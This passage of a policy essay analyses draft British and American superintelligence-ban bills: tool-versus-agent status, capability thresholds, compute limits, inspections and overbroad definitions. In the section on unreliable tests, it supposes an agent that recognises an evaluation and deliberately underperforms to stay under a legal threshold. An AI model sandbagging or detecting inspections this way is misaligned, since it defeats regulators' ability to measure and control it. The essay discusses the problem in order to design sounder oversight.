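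The words "the people with access to it" are meant to avoid both results. Once a company publishes a model's weights, anybody can add the loop, so the law should treat the published model as an agent from the start. A model that stays on the company's servers could count as a tool, as long as the company can see when a customer automatically feeds its answers back into it and can cut that customer off. The same weights could therefore be a tool in one setting and an agent in another. A provider that didn't watch for loops would lose the tool classification.

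The IAEA uses a similar idea for nuclear material. It estimates how long a state would need to turn each type into parts for a bomb, which is seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. It more frequently inspects material that a state could convert quickly. The AI version would measure how much time and money it takes to turn a permitted system into a forbidden one. Developers could test this by giving a team the model and a deadline. Until somebody does, the figures of 30 days and 1 percent are only placeholders.

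Under the four clauses, the general agent is forbidden once it is good enough at obtaining money and computers. The coding agent is legal as long as its sandbox holds or its skills stay below the threshold. The question-answerer is legal only for users who make their own decisions rather than obey its answers. The provider sees only questions and answers, so it could not tell which users are obeying it, though it could perhaps refuse to produce complete plans for the listed tasks.

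### Vague words and long sentences

Governments have doubted that anyone can define superintelligence well enough to legislate. The British minister Baroness Lloyd, in a written answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around both AGI and superintelligence, although people must take the possibility seriously. The objection is stronger for a criminal law, because people should be able to know beforehand whether they are committing a crime. Under the British draft, an improvement is "material" if a relevant expert would see a meaningful increase in the skill. Two experts could easily disagree about this, and a life sentence might depend on which of them the jury believed.

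Some criminal offences already rest on vague standards. In England, dangerous driving means driving far below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver, and a driver who kills someone that way can go to prison for life. Jurors can apply that standard because they know what careful driving looks like, but nobody has comparable experience of careful AI development. A regulator could build that experience by publishing tests, thresholds and rulings on real cases before any prosecution. Section 13 of the British draft lets the minister prescribe thresholds as evidence of a material improvement, which is a sensible start.

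The alternative is a numerical threshold that needs no judgement, such as MIRI's 10²⁴ operations, so a developer knows in advance whether a training run will exceed it. But the threshold measures computation rather than what a model can do, and it goes out of date. Epoch AI has estimated that better methods cut the computation needed for a given performance by about two thirds a year. At that rate, after a little under three years, a run of 10²⁴ operations would be enough to produce a model as good as the original GPT-4. MIRI's draft deals with this by also restricting research into better methods, which means policing what researchers write and discuss.

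A computing limit therefore works best when it triggers an inspection and the decision about the system is based on tests. The Future of Life Institute's tiers and Cohen and colleagues' resource monitoring both allow this.

### When the tests are unreliable

Clauses on capability are only as reliable as the tests used to apply them. An agent that recognises a test might deliberately do badly to stay under a legal threshold. Its developer also has an incentive to seek a low score, since that keeps the product on the market.

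The British draft has a good way to keep a developer from training its next model to pass the tests. Under section 25, an inspector can test a company's system, forbid the company to watch or record the tests, and publish only general conclusions. Under the draft, prescribed tests are also never conclusive, so a company can't rely on a clean result if it had other warnings. None of this would work against an agent that can tell from the way the questions are put that it is being inspected.

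The problem is smaller for the fourth clause. A protein-design model has no information about regulations and does not try to pass tests. Its developer might still choose an easy test, or the testers might use the model clumsily, but these are ordinary errors that more effort could reduce. Tests of dangerous knowledge in a tool should therefore be more reliable than tests of whether an agent will obey.

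For agents, a cautious regulator could set the limit well below the dangerous level. Suppose a system becomes dangerous at 80 points on a hacking test, and later work has shown that first tests underestimate models by up to 15 points. The legal limit should then be 65, though this would also outlaw some harmless systems that score between 65 and 80. The regulator could also put the burden of proof on the developer, which for now would amount to a ban on the most capable agents.

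### Rules that cover too much

In evidence published by the UK Parliament, the group PauseAI UK proposed rules for "autonomous or adaptive" systems based on machine learning, partly to exclude AI that poses no additional threat. But a system needs only one of these properties to qualify, so the definition covers self-driving cars, which are autonomous, and possibly spam filters, which adapt to new messages without guidance.

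The British draft's treatment of financial skills has a similar problem. A system has these skills if it can independently obtain or direct enough money to buy services or hire staff, so an automated trading program of the kind that banks have used for decades might qualify. The draft's list is meant for skills that indicate closeness to superintelligence, but the minister must include all four skills, whatever level a particular system has reached. A threshold would fix much of this. The draft already softens the effect by requiring that the burden on developers be proportionate to the risk and that the minister tell Parliament why the required precautions don't restrict more than they need to.

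Casar told reporters that the American bill would not pause all AI systems, and he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. The bill's precursor list makes that promise hard to keep, because a model that helps design medicines can often help design poisons. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously and called for "a more measured approach".

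The simplest improvement to both bills would be to stop punishing precursors as if they were the forbidden system. The NPT bans nuclear explosives outright but leaves enrichment legal under inspection. A British bill that followed this pattern would reserve life sentences, and the rule that good intentions are no defence, for systems that meet the full definition. The security firm with its break-in agent would need a licence and would have to accept inspections. If it refused, the minister could use the emergency powers in section 29 of the draft to halt a specific activity for six months at a time, without proof that anyone had broken the law.
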